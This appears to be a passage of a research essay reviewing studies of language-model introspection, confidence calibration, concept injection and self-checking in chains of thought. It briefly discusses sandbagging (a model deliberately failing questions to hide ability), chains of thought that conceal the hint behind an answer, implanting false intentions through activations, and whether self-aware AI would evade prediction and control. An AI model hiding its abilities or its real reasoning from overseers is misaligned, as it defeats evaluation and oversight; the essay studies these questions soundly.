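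By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more cautious, which let it profit from its modest ability to tell which jobs it could do, though that ability had not improved. For example, a model that accepts half the offers and succeeds at 65% of those earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 15 cents per offer. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, which suggests that these estimates reflect something that guides their behaviour. But every model overestimated its chances, even after failing repeatedly.

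The last experiment used 499 longer software tasks, on which models could take up to 70 actions such as opening a file or running a test. After each action, the researchers asked the model how likely it was to solve the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know the task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than they had been at the first step.

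Barkan and colleagues also expected reasoning models to do better, because their training might encourage them to notice mistakes and change course, but these models did about as well as the others or worse. Sha and colleagues found something similar, according to Liu and colleagues' summary. Long chains of thought improved the models' answers but made their confidence less reliable for telling right answers from wrong ones, and in some model families the smallest reasoning models were best at judging themselves. Sha and colleagues used only digit-manipulation tasks, so their results may not apply to other kinds of reasoning.

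These results suggest that training a model to reason does not automatically make it better at judging its own performance. They may not hold for the latest models, because the newest that Barkan and colleagues tested, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025.

Poor self-assessment also limits some kinds of deception. Suppose a model tries to hide its ability by scoring only 45% on a test. If it expects to get 90% right when it tries, it might try on half the questions and deliberately fail the rest. But if its true success rate is 70%, it will score 35%. Barkan and colleagues suggest that evaluators could probably detect such errors.

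### Choosing whether to answer

A model could state a sensible probability by imitating how people talk about hard questions. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided such self-reports by borrowing a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial.

In his Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions in an ordinary test. It later sees each question again and, to maximise its team's score, can either answer it or pass it to a teammate whose record on earlier questions it has seen. If the model has a usable signal of its own confidence, it should delegate the questions it got wrong in the first test more often than those it got right.

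It could also do this by recognising questions that look hard to everyone. Ackerman therefore statistically controlled for visible features such as the question's topic, length and human-rated difficulty. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured the remaining correlation between being right in the first test and choosing to answer in the game.

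Many of the 17 models showed a statistically significant correlation, and newer models generally did better. But the highest correlation was only 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Correctness is an imperfect measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman instead measured confidence by how evenly the model spread its probability over the multiple-choice options, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The model can't use those probabilities while making its decision, because the network calculates them in its final step. Ackerman suggests that it may use an earlier internal signal related to them.

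Other influences were often at least as strong as this signal. Several models delegated factual questions that asked for a number, even though they were better than average at those. Some rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose when to delegate well enough to raise the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual questions.

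The game makes imitation a less likely explanation, because the model has to express its confidence through an unfamiliar choice and gains nothing by sounding modest. But it doesn't rule imitation out, because a developer might, for example, have trained a model to treat certain subjects as its weak points. Ackerman also acknowledges that his controls may have missed some visible signs of difficulty.

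### Predicting one's own answers

A model might also be able to predict its own responses. In 2024, Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same information about that behaviour. They did worse when the behaviour was complicated or unlike their training examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that the ability came from special training, and that a model might simply work out its answer and then describe it. Lloyd's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a model needs little computation to simulate itself when the decision is a short answer.

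Plunkett and colleagues tested a different kind of self-knowledge. They trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different features, then asked the models what the weights were. Their answers were accurate. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have learned them from human writing, so imitation doesn't explain the result. But training may have stored the weights as a fact about the model, much as someone can know they are left-handed without watching themselves write.

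Ackerman tested whether models can predict their own answers without special training, using what he calls the Second Chance Game. The model sees a question from an earlier test, learns that its previous answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one. It doesn't see the earlier answer, so it needs to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the message was that the earlier answer had been lost in transmission. He then calculated:

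score = (changes in the game − changes after the neutral message) ÷ (100% − changes after the neutral message)

If a model changes 65% of its answers in the game and 30% after the neutral message, its score is (65 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30) = 0.5. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1, but the best models scored only about 0.5.

A model could also raise its score without knowing its earlier answer, so Ackerman looked for signs of cheaper strategies:

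- If a model picked at random, it would do no better than chance on the questions it had previously got wrong. All the models with raised scores did better than chance.
- If it picked options that seemed implausible, it would not tend to choose the option it had ranked second in the first test. Most of the models did tend to choose it.
- If it made its choice noisier, it would spread its probability more evenly over the options. Several models did this, so noise might explain their scores.

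Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, passed all these checks on both sets of questions, but their self-prediction seems unlike a person's. Someone who knows what they said last time should find it easy to say something else, but the models were least likely to change the answers they had given with the most confidence.

### Injecting a concept

All these tests use a model's behaviour as evidence of its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, changed the internal state directly and checked whether this affected what the model reported.

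A network processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with every new token. The experiment, called concept injection, has five steps:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations in one layer just before the model starts to answer.
2. He does the same for many other words, and subtracts the average of those activations from the ones for "bread". The result is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
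3. In a new conversation, he tells the model that he can inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. As the model processes the question and writes its answer, he adds the bread vector to its activations in the chosen layer. If h is the original list of activations, v is the vector and α is the strength of the injection, the new activations are h + αv.
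5. He repeats the question without any injection, to see how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought and identified it correctly. The report also had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model might have inferred the injection from its own words. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported that something was odd.

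Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials using 50 randomly selected words, at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never reported a thought when there was none, and neither did the other released Claude models in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below the 20% success rate.

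Imitation can't explain this difference. A model can learn from novels how people describe a thought that comes from nowhere, but the prompt doesn't reveal whether a given trial includes an injection or which word the researcher chose. Imitation could still explain other parts of the answer, such as Opus 4.1's remark that the thought arrived "like a gentle intrusion or a whisper". Nobody can check that description, and Lindsey warns that such details may be made up.

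He also tested two less interesting explanations. The injection might make the model say "yes" to everything, so he tried it with unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The injection might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and "I detect a thought about bread" might be the easiest way to do so. He therefore told the model to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

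This ability is fragile. Models often miss a weak injection, and a strong one can make a model write about the concept instead of answering the question, as when a model with "vegetables" in its activations writes that fruits and vegetables are good for it. When Opus 4.1 was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", with no explanation of the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Models not yet trained to be assistants showed no net ability, because they reported injected thoughts at least as often when nothing had been injected.

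In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey made a model appear to have answered a question with the unrelated word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he also inserted the bread vector into its activations from before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as intentional and explain why it had chosen it. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations, not only the text, to judge whether it meant to write something. This also means that someone with access to those activations can give the model a false memory of its intentions.

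### Detecting that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate in any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
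| Highest rate of naming the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False positives without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

These percentages exclude garbled and irrelevant answers, so they aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's. Both models detected injections much more often than they identified the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, rather than the near misses, such as "river" for "ocean", that we would expect if the models had partial knowledge of the content.

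The researchers also found ways to change identification while leaving detection almost the same. When they replaced the model's original acknowledgement of the instructions, "Ok", with the concept itself, such as "Bread", the share of correct identifications rose sharply. In one layer of Qwen, it went from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection in any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. When they stopped the injection before Qwen started to answer, it detected nearly as many injections as before but mentioned the right concept much less often in the later layers.

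The timing also supports this account. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the answer, while right ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Qwen seems to first detect that something is unusual and then guess, naming the right concept only if the continuing injection pushes its answer that way.

Some of the apparent detection may not be real. When Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen and asked whether a different model had received an injection, it sometimes answered "yes", and in many layers it did so as often as when asked about itself. In one of the more reliable settings, 29% of the time it said that it could feel hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injections at a higher rate than either figure in that layer, so they conclude that the effect is real in some layers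 but smaller than the raw detection rates.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, give some evidence that models can recover the content too. They injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model. By default, the model almost always denied an injection, with a detection rate of 0.3%. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false positives increased by only 0.6%. The document also raised the information its answers gave about which of nine concepts had been injected from 0.61 bits to 1.05. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts every time would take 3.17 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection also makes the model more likely to produce the concept's name, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model recognised the concept in its own activations.

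Detection seems to depend partly on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes similar experiments with Google's Gemma 3, in which a simple formula applied to the concept vectors accounted for 44.4% of the variation in detection. This is compatible with the warning-light account, because some concepts may disturb the activations more than others.

Singh and colleagues ask whether the models detect injections or only notice that something is strange. They added trials in which they did not alter the activations but began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with bread. Everything you want to say somehow relates to bread." When the only options were an injected thought or no interference, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also often reported an injected thought when only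 the prompt was strange. Given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Llama mostly reported an injection, and Qwen mostly reported no interference.

Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models because it requires access to the activations. Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that Claude can tell the difference in some cases. He injected "bread" while the models were reading an unrelated sentence. When he asked what they were thinking about, they could often name the injected word. When he asked them to copy out the sentence instead, they could still do so correctly, so the injection hadn't simply made them misread it.

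Singh and colleagues also argue that even perfect detection wouldn't be enough. A one-line rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations were unusually large, and it would be right every time without representing anything about the model's thinking. They require a second-order state, which is a state about another state. For example, the thought "I was only guessing" is about an earlier answer. Lindsey's definition includes a similar condition, and he accepts that his experiments give only indirect evidence of it.

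How much these experiments matter for premise 3 depends on what "reasoning about reasoning" requires. Some models sometimes have an internal signal that affects their reports, which would satisfy a weak definition. A stricter definition would require the model to represent its own reasoning as reasoning, and none of these experiments has established that.

### Neurofeedback for language models

In human neurofeedback, people watch a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. Ji-An and colleagues adapted the idea for language models in 2025. Singh and colleagues describe this method and repeat part of it.

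Ji-An and colleagues chose a direction in the space of possible activations and measured how far along it a model's activations lay when the model read a sentence. They labelled each sentence "high" or "low" according to the result, then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to predict the label of a new one. Models could do this better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that models can monitor their activations. They also found that models could report or control only a small part of the full range of activation patterns.

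The sentences described everyday actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and some of the actions were morally wrong. If the activations are high for wrong actions and low for innocent ones, a model can predict the labels by judging the actions, as a careful reader could, without any access to its activations.

Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels for right and wrong before using them to choose a direction. The new direction still measured a real property of the activations, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to what they could have scored by always choosing the more common label. In a separate version, the experimenters chose the direction without moral labels, and a simple classifier that saw only the network's initial representation of the words predicted the labels at least as well as the model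 did.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used a similar test for competing answers. They gave models false information, for example that the capital of France is New York, and let them reason before answering. To measure how strongly each answer was present, they copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run of the same model and checked whether it produced "Paris" or "New York". They then asked the model to predict whether its measurement was in the low, middle or high group.

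The two models in this study were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the names alone, such as "Paris" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time, without access to the rest of the prompt or any sign that it contained a false claim. The names may be enough because models are harder to sway on facts that appeared more often in their training data.

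Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to raise or lower their activations along the chosen direction, and the models could do so to some extent. This would be the control part of metacognition, but Singh and colleagues object that a model might succeed just by writing different sentences, which we already know it can do.

Lindsey gave models a fixed sentence to copy out, so that their text would be the same under different instructions. He told them either to think about aquariums while writing it or not to, and measured how strongly "aquariums" was present in their activations. It was stronger when they were told to think about aquariums, but above the normal level in both cases. Both prompts contained the word, so reading it can't explain the difference. All the models in the study showed this effect, including the weaker ones. This is evidence that instructions can change a model's activations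 without changing its text, though it doesn't show that the model monitors the result.

### Who has the better view of the activations

Ackerman suggests that a self-aware AI might "be harder to predict and thus control", because it would have internal information that nobody else has. This reasoning is close to the argument from premises 1, 3 and 4.

Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can record all of its activations, and the experiments suggest that researchers can often learn more from them than the model can. In trials where Qwen and Llama denied detecting an injection, Lederman and Mahowald converted the activations in the middle layers into token probabilities, as if those layers were the last. The odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. The middle layers contained evidence of the injection, but later layers suppressed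 it before it reached the answer.

Researchers can also use activations to predict and change what a model does next. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that the relative strength of competing answers during reasoning predicted the model's final answer. Strengthening one of the competing answers steered the final answer with a success rate of 66.7% to 85.4%.

Scriven's avoider could escape prediction only if he knew everything the predictor knew. A model that detects an injected concept a fifth of the time has much less information about its internal state than the researcher who chose the concept and can read every layer. Better introspection might narrow this gap, but someone with a full record of the model's activations would still have all the information that introspection gives the model.

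A model could have information about itself that customers who see only its text don't have. Whether this makes it less predictable to them depends on how it uses the information. If it could reliably recognise the tasks it was going to fail and declined them, it would be easier for customers to predict, because they could expect it to succeed at the tasks it accepted.

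## Whether self-checking in a chain of thought is metacognition

Reasoning models often write "wait" partway through a chain of thought, recheck a step and switch to another method. This looks like a person monitoring their own thinking, and it is the most visible evidence for premise 3, that reasoning models reason about their own reasoning.

### How models learn to write "wait"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that lets users read its whole chain of thought. The company also described an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without human-written examples. Partway through its training, while solving an equation, R1-Zero interrupted its solution, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek's researchers presented this as a sign that the model had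 learned to rethink without anyone teaching it how.

Reinforcement learning can encourage such behaviour even if it rewards only correct answers. In a common method, each round of training has four steps:

1. The program generates several attempts at the same problem, for example eight.
2. It compares each final answer with the known solution, and gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
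3. It subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the attempts with positive scores more likely, and those in the other attempts less likely.

Suppose both successful attempts started with a mistake, continued with "wait" and then fixed it. The word "wait" gets the same credit as every other token in those attempts. Over thousands of problems, it becomes more common if attempts that contain it succeed more often than those that don't. But a needless check after a correct answer also gets full credit if the final answer stays correct, which may be one reason these models check so much.

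Ordinary training examples rarely include mistakes and corrections, because people prefer polished answers. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in several collections of examples. The median number per example was zero in five ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found phrases like those in the "aha moment" in the output of the base model that DeepSeek started from, before any reinforcement learning. A base model learns to predict ordinary text, and people sometimes write "wait, that's wrong" when they work through a problem in public. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened a tendency the model already had.

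### Three questions about a check

Metacognition, as Nelson and Narens described it, requires both monitoring and control. Whether a check in a chain of thought qualifies depends on what it is about and what it does, so we can ask three questions:

- Is the check about the model's own process, or only about the problem?
- Does it change what follows?
- Does it use anything that another reader of the same text would lack?

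A check could count as metacognition even if the answer to the last question is no, because metacognition doesn't require introspection. But the answer matters for prediction, because a model that relies only on its visible text has no private information about itself.

Suppose a model has to work out how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. It writes that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, which makes 53. It then continues with three more remarks:

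| What the model writes | Is it about the model's own process? | Does it change what follows? | Does it use anything another reader would lack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, 15 is a multiple of both, so I've counted some numbers twice. There are 6 of them, so the answer is 47." | Partly, because it identifies a mistake in an earlier step | Yes, the answer changes from 53 to 47 | No, the mistake is visible in the text |
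| "I often slip up with overlapping groups, so I'll try a smaller case." | Yes, if it is true | Yes, the model does an extra check | Possibly, if training stored something about the model's weak points |
| "Up to 15, the method gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, which is right." | No, it is about the numbers | No, the answer is still 47 | No |

The remark about often slipping up sounds the most like metacognition, but it is also easy to imitate, because textbooks give students the same warning. A researcher could check whether the remark is true by testing whether the model makes more mistakes with overlapping groups than with other problems. They could also delete the remark and let the model continue from that point, to see whether the rest of the reasoning changes.

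When a model checks a chain of thought, the check may depend little on whose reasoning it is. Suppose we stop a model halfway through a problem and replace its chain of thought with one that another model wrote. The first model continues, "Wait, I forgot to carry the 1." It didn't forget anything, because it never did that sum. But it would have continued in the same way if it had written the same text itself, because the network's calculation is the same, apart from rounding, whoever wrote the text.

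The model might still have a clue that the inserted reasoning isn't its own, because its activations can reflect how unlikely it would have been to write that text. In Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", models normally disowned a word he had inserted into their answers. A human reader would lack this clue, but a copy of the model reading the same text would have it.

### How often a check changes the answer

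Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, investigated whether self-checks fix wrong answers or only confirm answers already reached. They ran eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and collected 3,427 chains of thought from each model. A language model marked every place where a chain of thought reached a possible final answer. People reviewed 426 of these marks and judged 94% to be correct.

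The researchers treated everything after the first answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. Usually, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A good check should confirm a right answer, so a high rate of confirmation isn't necessarily a fault. The share of wrong answers that the checks correct matters more. If a model's first answers are right 75% of the time and its final answers are right 77.5% of the time, its checks have corrected a net 2.5 of every 25 wrong answers, or one in ten.

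The models also reflected more on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. They seem to regulate their reasoning badly, like a student who spends most of her revision time on words she already knows. *First Try Matters* doesn't count checks that come before the first full answer, such as fixing a slip in the middle of a calculation, and these might be more useful. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may correct themselves more often.

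Training on long, reflective examples can help even if reflection rarely fixes answers. Kang and colleagues cut chains of thought off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained two ordinary models on each version, using the same total number of tokens. Models trained on the six-answer version were 4.05 percentage points more accurate than those trained on the one-answer version. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3, so the examples taught the models to solve problems more than to catch their own mistakes.

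Other researchers have tried to remove the unnecessary checks. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes reflections that merely affirm the reasoning before them, including one that comes after the model has given the correct answer. Kang and colleagues found that stopping the reasoning after a few plausible answers had appeared reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%.

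### The same mistake under two labels

Tsui ran a version of the thought experiment. He gave a model a wrong statement, such as "1 + 1 is 3", once in the user's message and once as the start of the model's own answer, which the model could then continue. The wording was otherwise identical, so a model that corrected the error only in the user's message must have had the information to correct it in its own answer too.

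He measured the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the mistake is in the model's answer ÷ success rate when it is in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 28% of the time after its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28 ÷ 0.80 = 65%. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models were much worse at checking text that appeared to be their own, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had special knowledge of their own thinking.

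Besides the label, the mistake's position could explain the effect, because a mistake in the user's message comes before a new reply, while one in the model's answer comes in the middle of a reply. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the text's role in the conversation, and doesn't claim that the models recognise authorship. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work hadn't formally explained why producing a token makes a model less likely to detect a mistake in it.

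Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. For example, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off reached the right answer 4.5% of the time after mistakes in its own answer, but 79.3% of the time when "Wait" was added. With its reasoning on, it scored 89.4%. Tsui added the word himself, so it can't have been a sign that the model had detected the mistake. It worked as a cue, probably because corrections often follow "wait" in the training text.

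Training can have a similar effect. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The tests were about mathematics, but more than 98% of the training examples weren't, so the model had learned a general habit of correcting itself and not just more mathematics.

Reasoning models had only a small blind spot, and in some cases did slightly better with mistakes labelled as their own. But a model with almost no blind spot can still often fail to correct mistakes. On one set of difficult problems, a reasoning model with 8 billion weights reached the right answer 49.1% of the time when the mistake was the user's and 48.9% when it was in the model's answer.

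Most of these mistakes came from other sources, which makes the comparison clean but may exaggerate the problem. In a separate test, Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

### Recovering from a wrong train of thought

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted much worse reasoning. They gave five versions of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, questions in mathematics, science and programming. Some inserted passages were empty rambling, while others answered an unrelated question, answered a slightly altered version of the original question, or answered the original question incorrectly.

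The researchers first showed the models these passages and asked whether they were helpful. The larger models identified irrelevant passages almost perfectly. The researchers then placed the same passages at the start of the models' own chains of thought and let them continue. Every type of passage reduced accuracy, in the worst case by 92% of its original level. A model could recognise that a discussion of photosynthesis didn't help with a problem about polynomials, but still carry on discussing photosynthesis when the passage appeared as its own reasoning.

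Larger models didn't always recover better. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, even though larger models were generally better at identifying unhelpful passages.

Yang and colleagues also read 30 cases in which the largest model failed after a short irrelevant passage was inserted. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the inserted text. In 29, it had at least one "aha moment", but it checked only steps within the wrong line of reasoning and never noticed that it was answering the wrong question. In 16 of 30 successes, the model did notice, by comparing its reasoning with the original question, which any other reader could have done.

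Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted passage helped most when the passage gave a wrong answer to the right question or a full answer to a slightly altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their normal accuracy.

These results don't conflict with the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models. His test compares how well a model corrects the same mistake under two labels, so a model that corrects few mistakes under either label can still have no blind spot. Yang and colleagues compared each model's performance with its normal performance, and their inserted passages could lead a model away from the question entirely.

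### What a chain of thought leaves out

We might expect a model that monitored its reasoning to track roughly how long it had been reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 failed to detect even the length of its own chains of thought. A simple program can count the tokens, so an outside reader can measure this length better than the model can. Two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output did have reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning they were. A network can therefore contain this kind of information, though that doesn't show that the model can report it or use it well.

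Marjanović and Patel (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 also tends to revisit earlier ways of framing a problem, which keeps it from trying new ones. Beyond a certain length, extra reasoning can make its answers worse.

A chain of thought can also omit the real reason for an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint must have influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time.

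Suppose one of these models writes several lines of algebra in support of C and then rechecks them. Rechecking the algebra doesn't examine how the model reached C, because the hint determined that answer. People do this too when they carefully defend a choice they made for another reason.

Newer models may be better at describing their decisions. According to Liu and colleagues, Cash and Oppenheimer found that models such as GPT-5 roughly matched people at explaining how much weight they had given to different factors, while the older GPT-4o did not. But Liu and colleagues also describe work by Lu and colleagues in which reflection often barely changed models' confidence. If a check is supposed to update a model's estimate of whether it is right, we would expect a larger effect.

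### Adding regulation from outside

Some researchers have tried to make models regulate their reasoning more deliberately. Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, wrote prompts based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of metacognition. The prompts tell a model to plan its approach, monitor its steps and evaluate the result. *Think²* reports a threefold increase in successful self-correction, based on answers that volunteers had rated without knowing which prompt produced them:

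| Prompt | Answers with an initial mistake | Mistakes successfully corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, monitor and evaluate | 24 | 12 (50%) |
| Think step by step | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| All the comparison prompts combined | 43 | 7 (16%) |

The threefold increase was from 16% to 50%. Compared with telling the model to think step by step, the rate only doubled, and with so few mistakes, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The prompts also led to different mistakes, some of which may have been easier to correct.

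The new prompt did not change the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, which scored 91.7% on the school-level problems in GSM8K with either that prompt or a plain one. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B, which had no reasoning training, fell from 80.7% to 69.6% with the new prompt. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the instructions distracted it from the mathematics. The volunteers preferred the structured answers as more trustworthy and self-aware about 84% of the time, but an answer can look more self-aware just because it has a section about monitoring.

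*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) assigns the monitoring to a separate model. This controller has 4 billion weights and reads a reasoning model's chain of thought as it develops. At the ends of paragraphs, it either lets the reasoning model continue or adds a short instruction to the text to be brief, skip unnecessary steps, or finish. The reasoning model's weights stay the same.

The controller learned through reinforcement learning. A wrong answer scored −1 however short it was, and a right answer scored 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for brevity:

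bonus = 0.5 × (longest correct attempt − this attempt) ÷ (longest correct attempt − shortest correct attempt)

If three correct attempts at a problem took 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they scored 1.5, 1.25 and 1. The scoring therefore rewarded the controller for stopping unnecessary checks, but not for stopping before the model had found the answer.

With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the controller raised average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points across benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, and shortened the output by 53.3%. It also worked with models not used in its training. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose by 2.9 points and the output shrank by 50.3%. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the output shrank by 45.6% but accuracy didn't improve.

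Training mattered more than the controller's general ability. When GPT-5.6-Luna, a much more advanced model, acted as the controller, the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 85.2% to 76.4%, because GPT-5.6-Luna often cut the reasoning short on hard problems. With the trained controller, accuracy rose to 88.0%. Training increased the share of decisions in which the small controller let the model continue on the hardest problems from 0.6% to 77.2%.

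*MetaCtrl* presents the controller as the meta-level in Nelson and Narens's framework and the reasoning model as the object level. The controller's decisions clearly change the reasoning that follows, but it has access only to the text, so it has no private access to the reasoning it regulates. An outside reader can therefore manage a model's reasoning better than the model can alone, at least for the models in these tests.

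### Functional metacognition or ordinary reasoning

On one interpretation, self-checking in a chain of thought is functional metacognition. The model assesses its own reasoning and sometimes changes its approach as a result, which matches the definition of monitoring and control. It doesn't matter that the reasoning is written down. A mathematician who finds a gap in her notes and changes her method is regulating her own thinking, even if a colleague could have found the same gap.

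On the other interpretation, the model is only doing ordinary reasoning about a text it wrote, using the same abilities it would use to find a mistake in a stranger's proof. Liu and colleagues describe a more sceptical version of this view, which holds that models have no real metacognition because they only reproduce patterns from their training data, one token at a time. That argument isn't enough by itself, since producing text one token at a time doesn't prevent a system from assessing its work and acting on the result.

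The experiments give better reasons to doubt that self-checking is metacognition. The word "wait" can trigger a correction even when a researcher inserts it, and a model may continue an irrelevant train of thought that it would reject if asked about it. The mathematician may also remember which steps she proved and which she guessed. Models have some internal signals of confidence, but none of these experiments shows that those signals prompt the checks in a chain of thought.

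One way to separate the interpretations would be to compare a model's checks of its own reasoning with an equally capable model's checks of the same text. If the first model were consistently better at finding its own mistakes, it would be using information about its reasoning that the text doesn't provide. Some reasoning models did slightly better in Tsui's tests when the text was labelled as their own, but this can't show that they had such information, because the models hadn't made the mistakes.

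Premise 3 is therefore true if "reasoning about reasoning" means assessing and revising one's earlier steps, although current evidence suggests that models often do this badly. The premise has much less support if the phrase means examining the process that actually produced those steps. The weaker meaning does little to support premise 1, because a predictor can read the same steps. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, someone who saw a model's first answer could usually have predicted its final one.

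## Whether longer reasoning makes a model less predictable

Premise 1 is that nobody can predict a system that reasons about its own reasoning. In a December 2024 talk at the AI conference NeurIPS, Ilya Sutskever said that AI becomes more unpredictable the more it reasons. This claim is weaker, and researchers can test it. According to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, he called the deep learning of the time very predictable but expected future systems that reason to be "incredibly unpredictable".

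Sutskever's example was that the best chess programs are unpredictable to the best human players. Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* also mentions AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go player Lee Sedol in 2016 and surprised experts with its 37th move. These programs choose moves by searching through many continuations of the game. They can surprise people without examining their own thinking, so the examples link unpredictability to skill and long calculation rather than to self-reflection.

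### Predicting the moves and predicting the result

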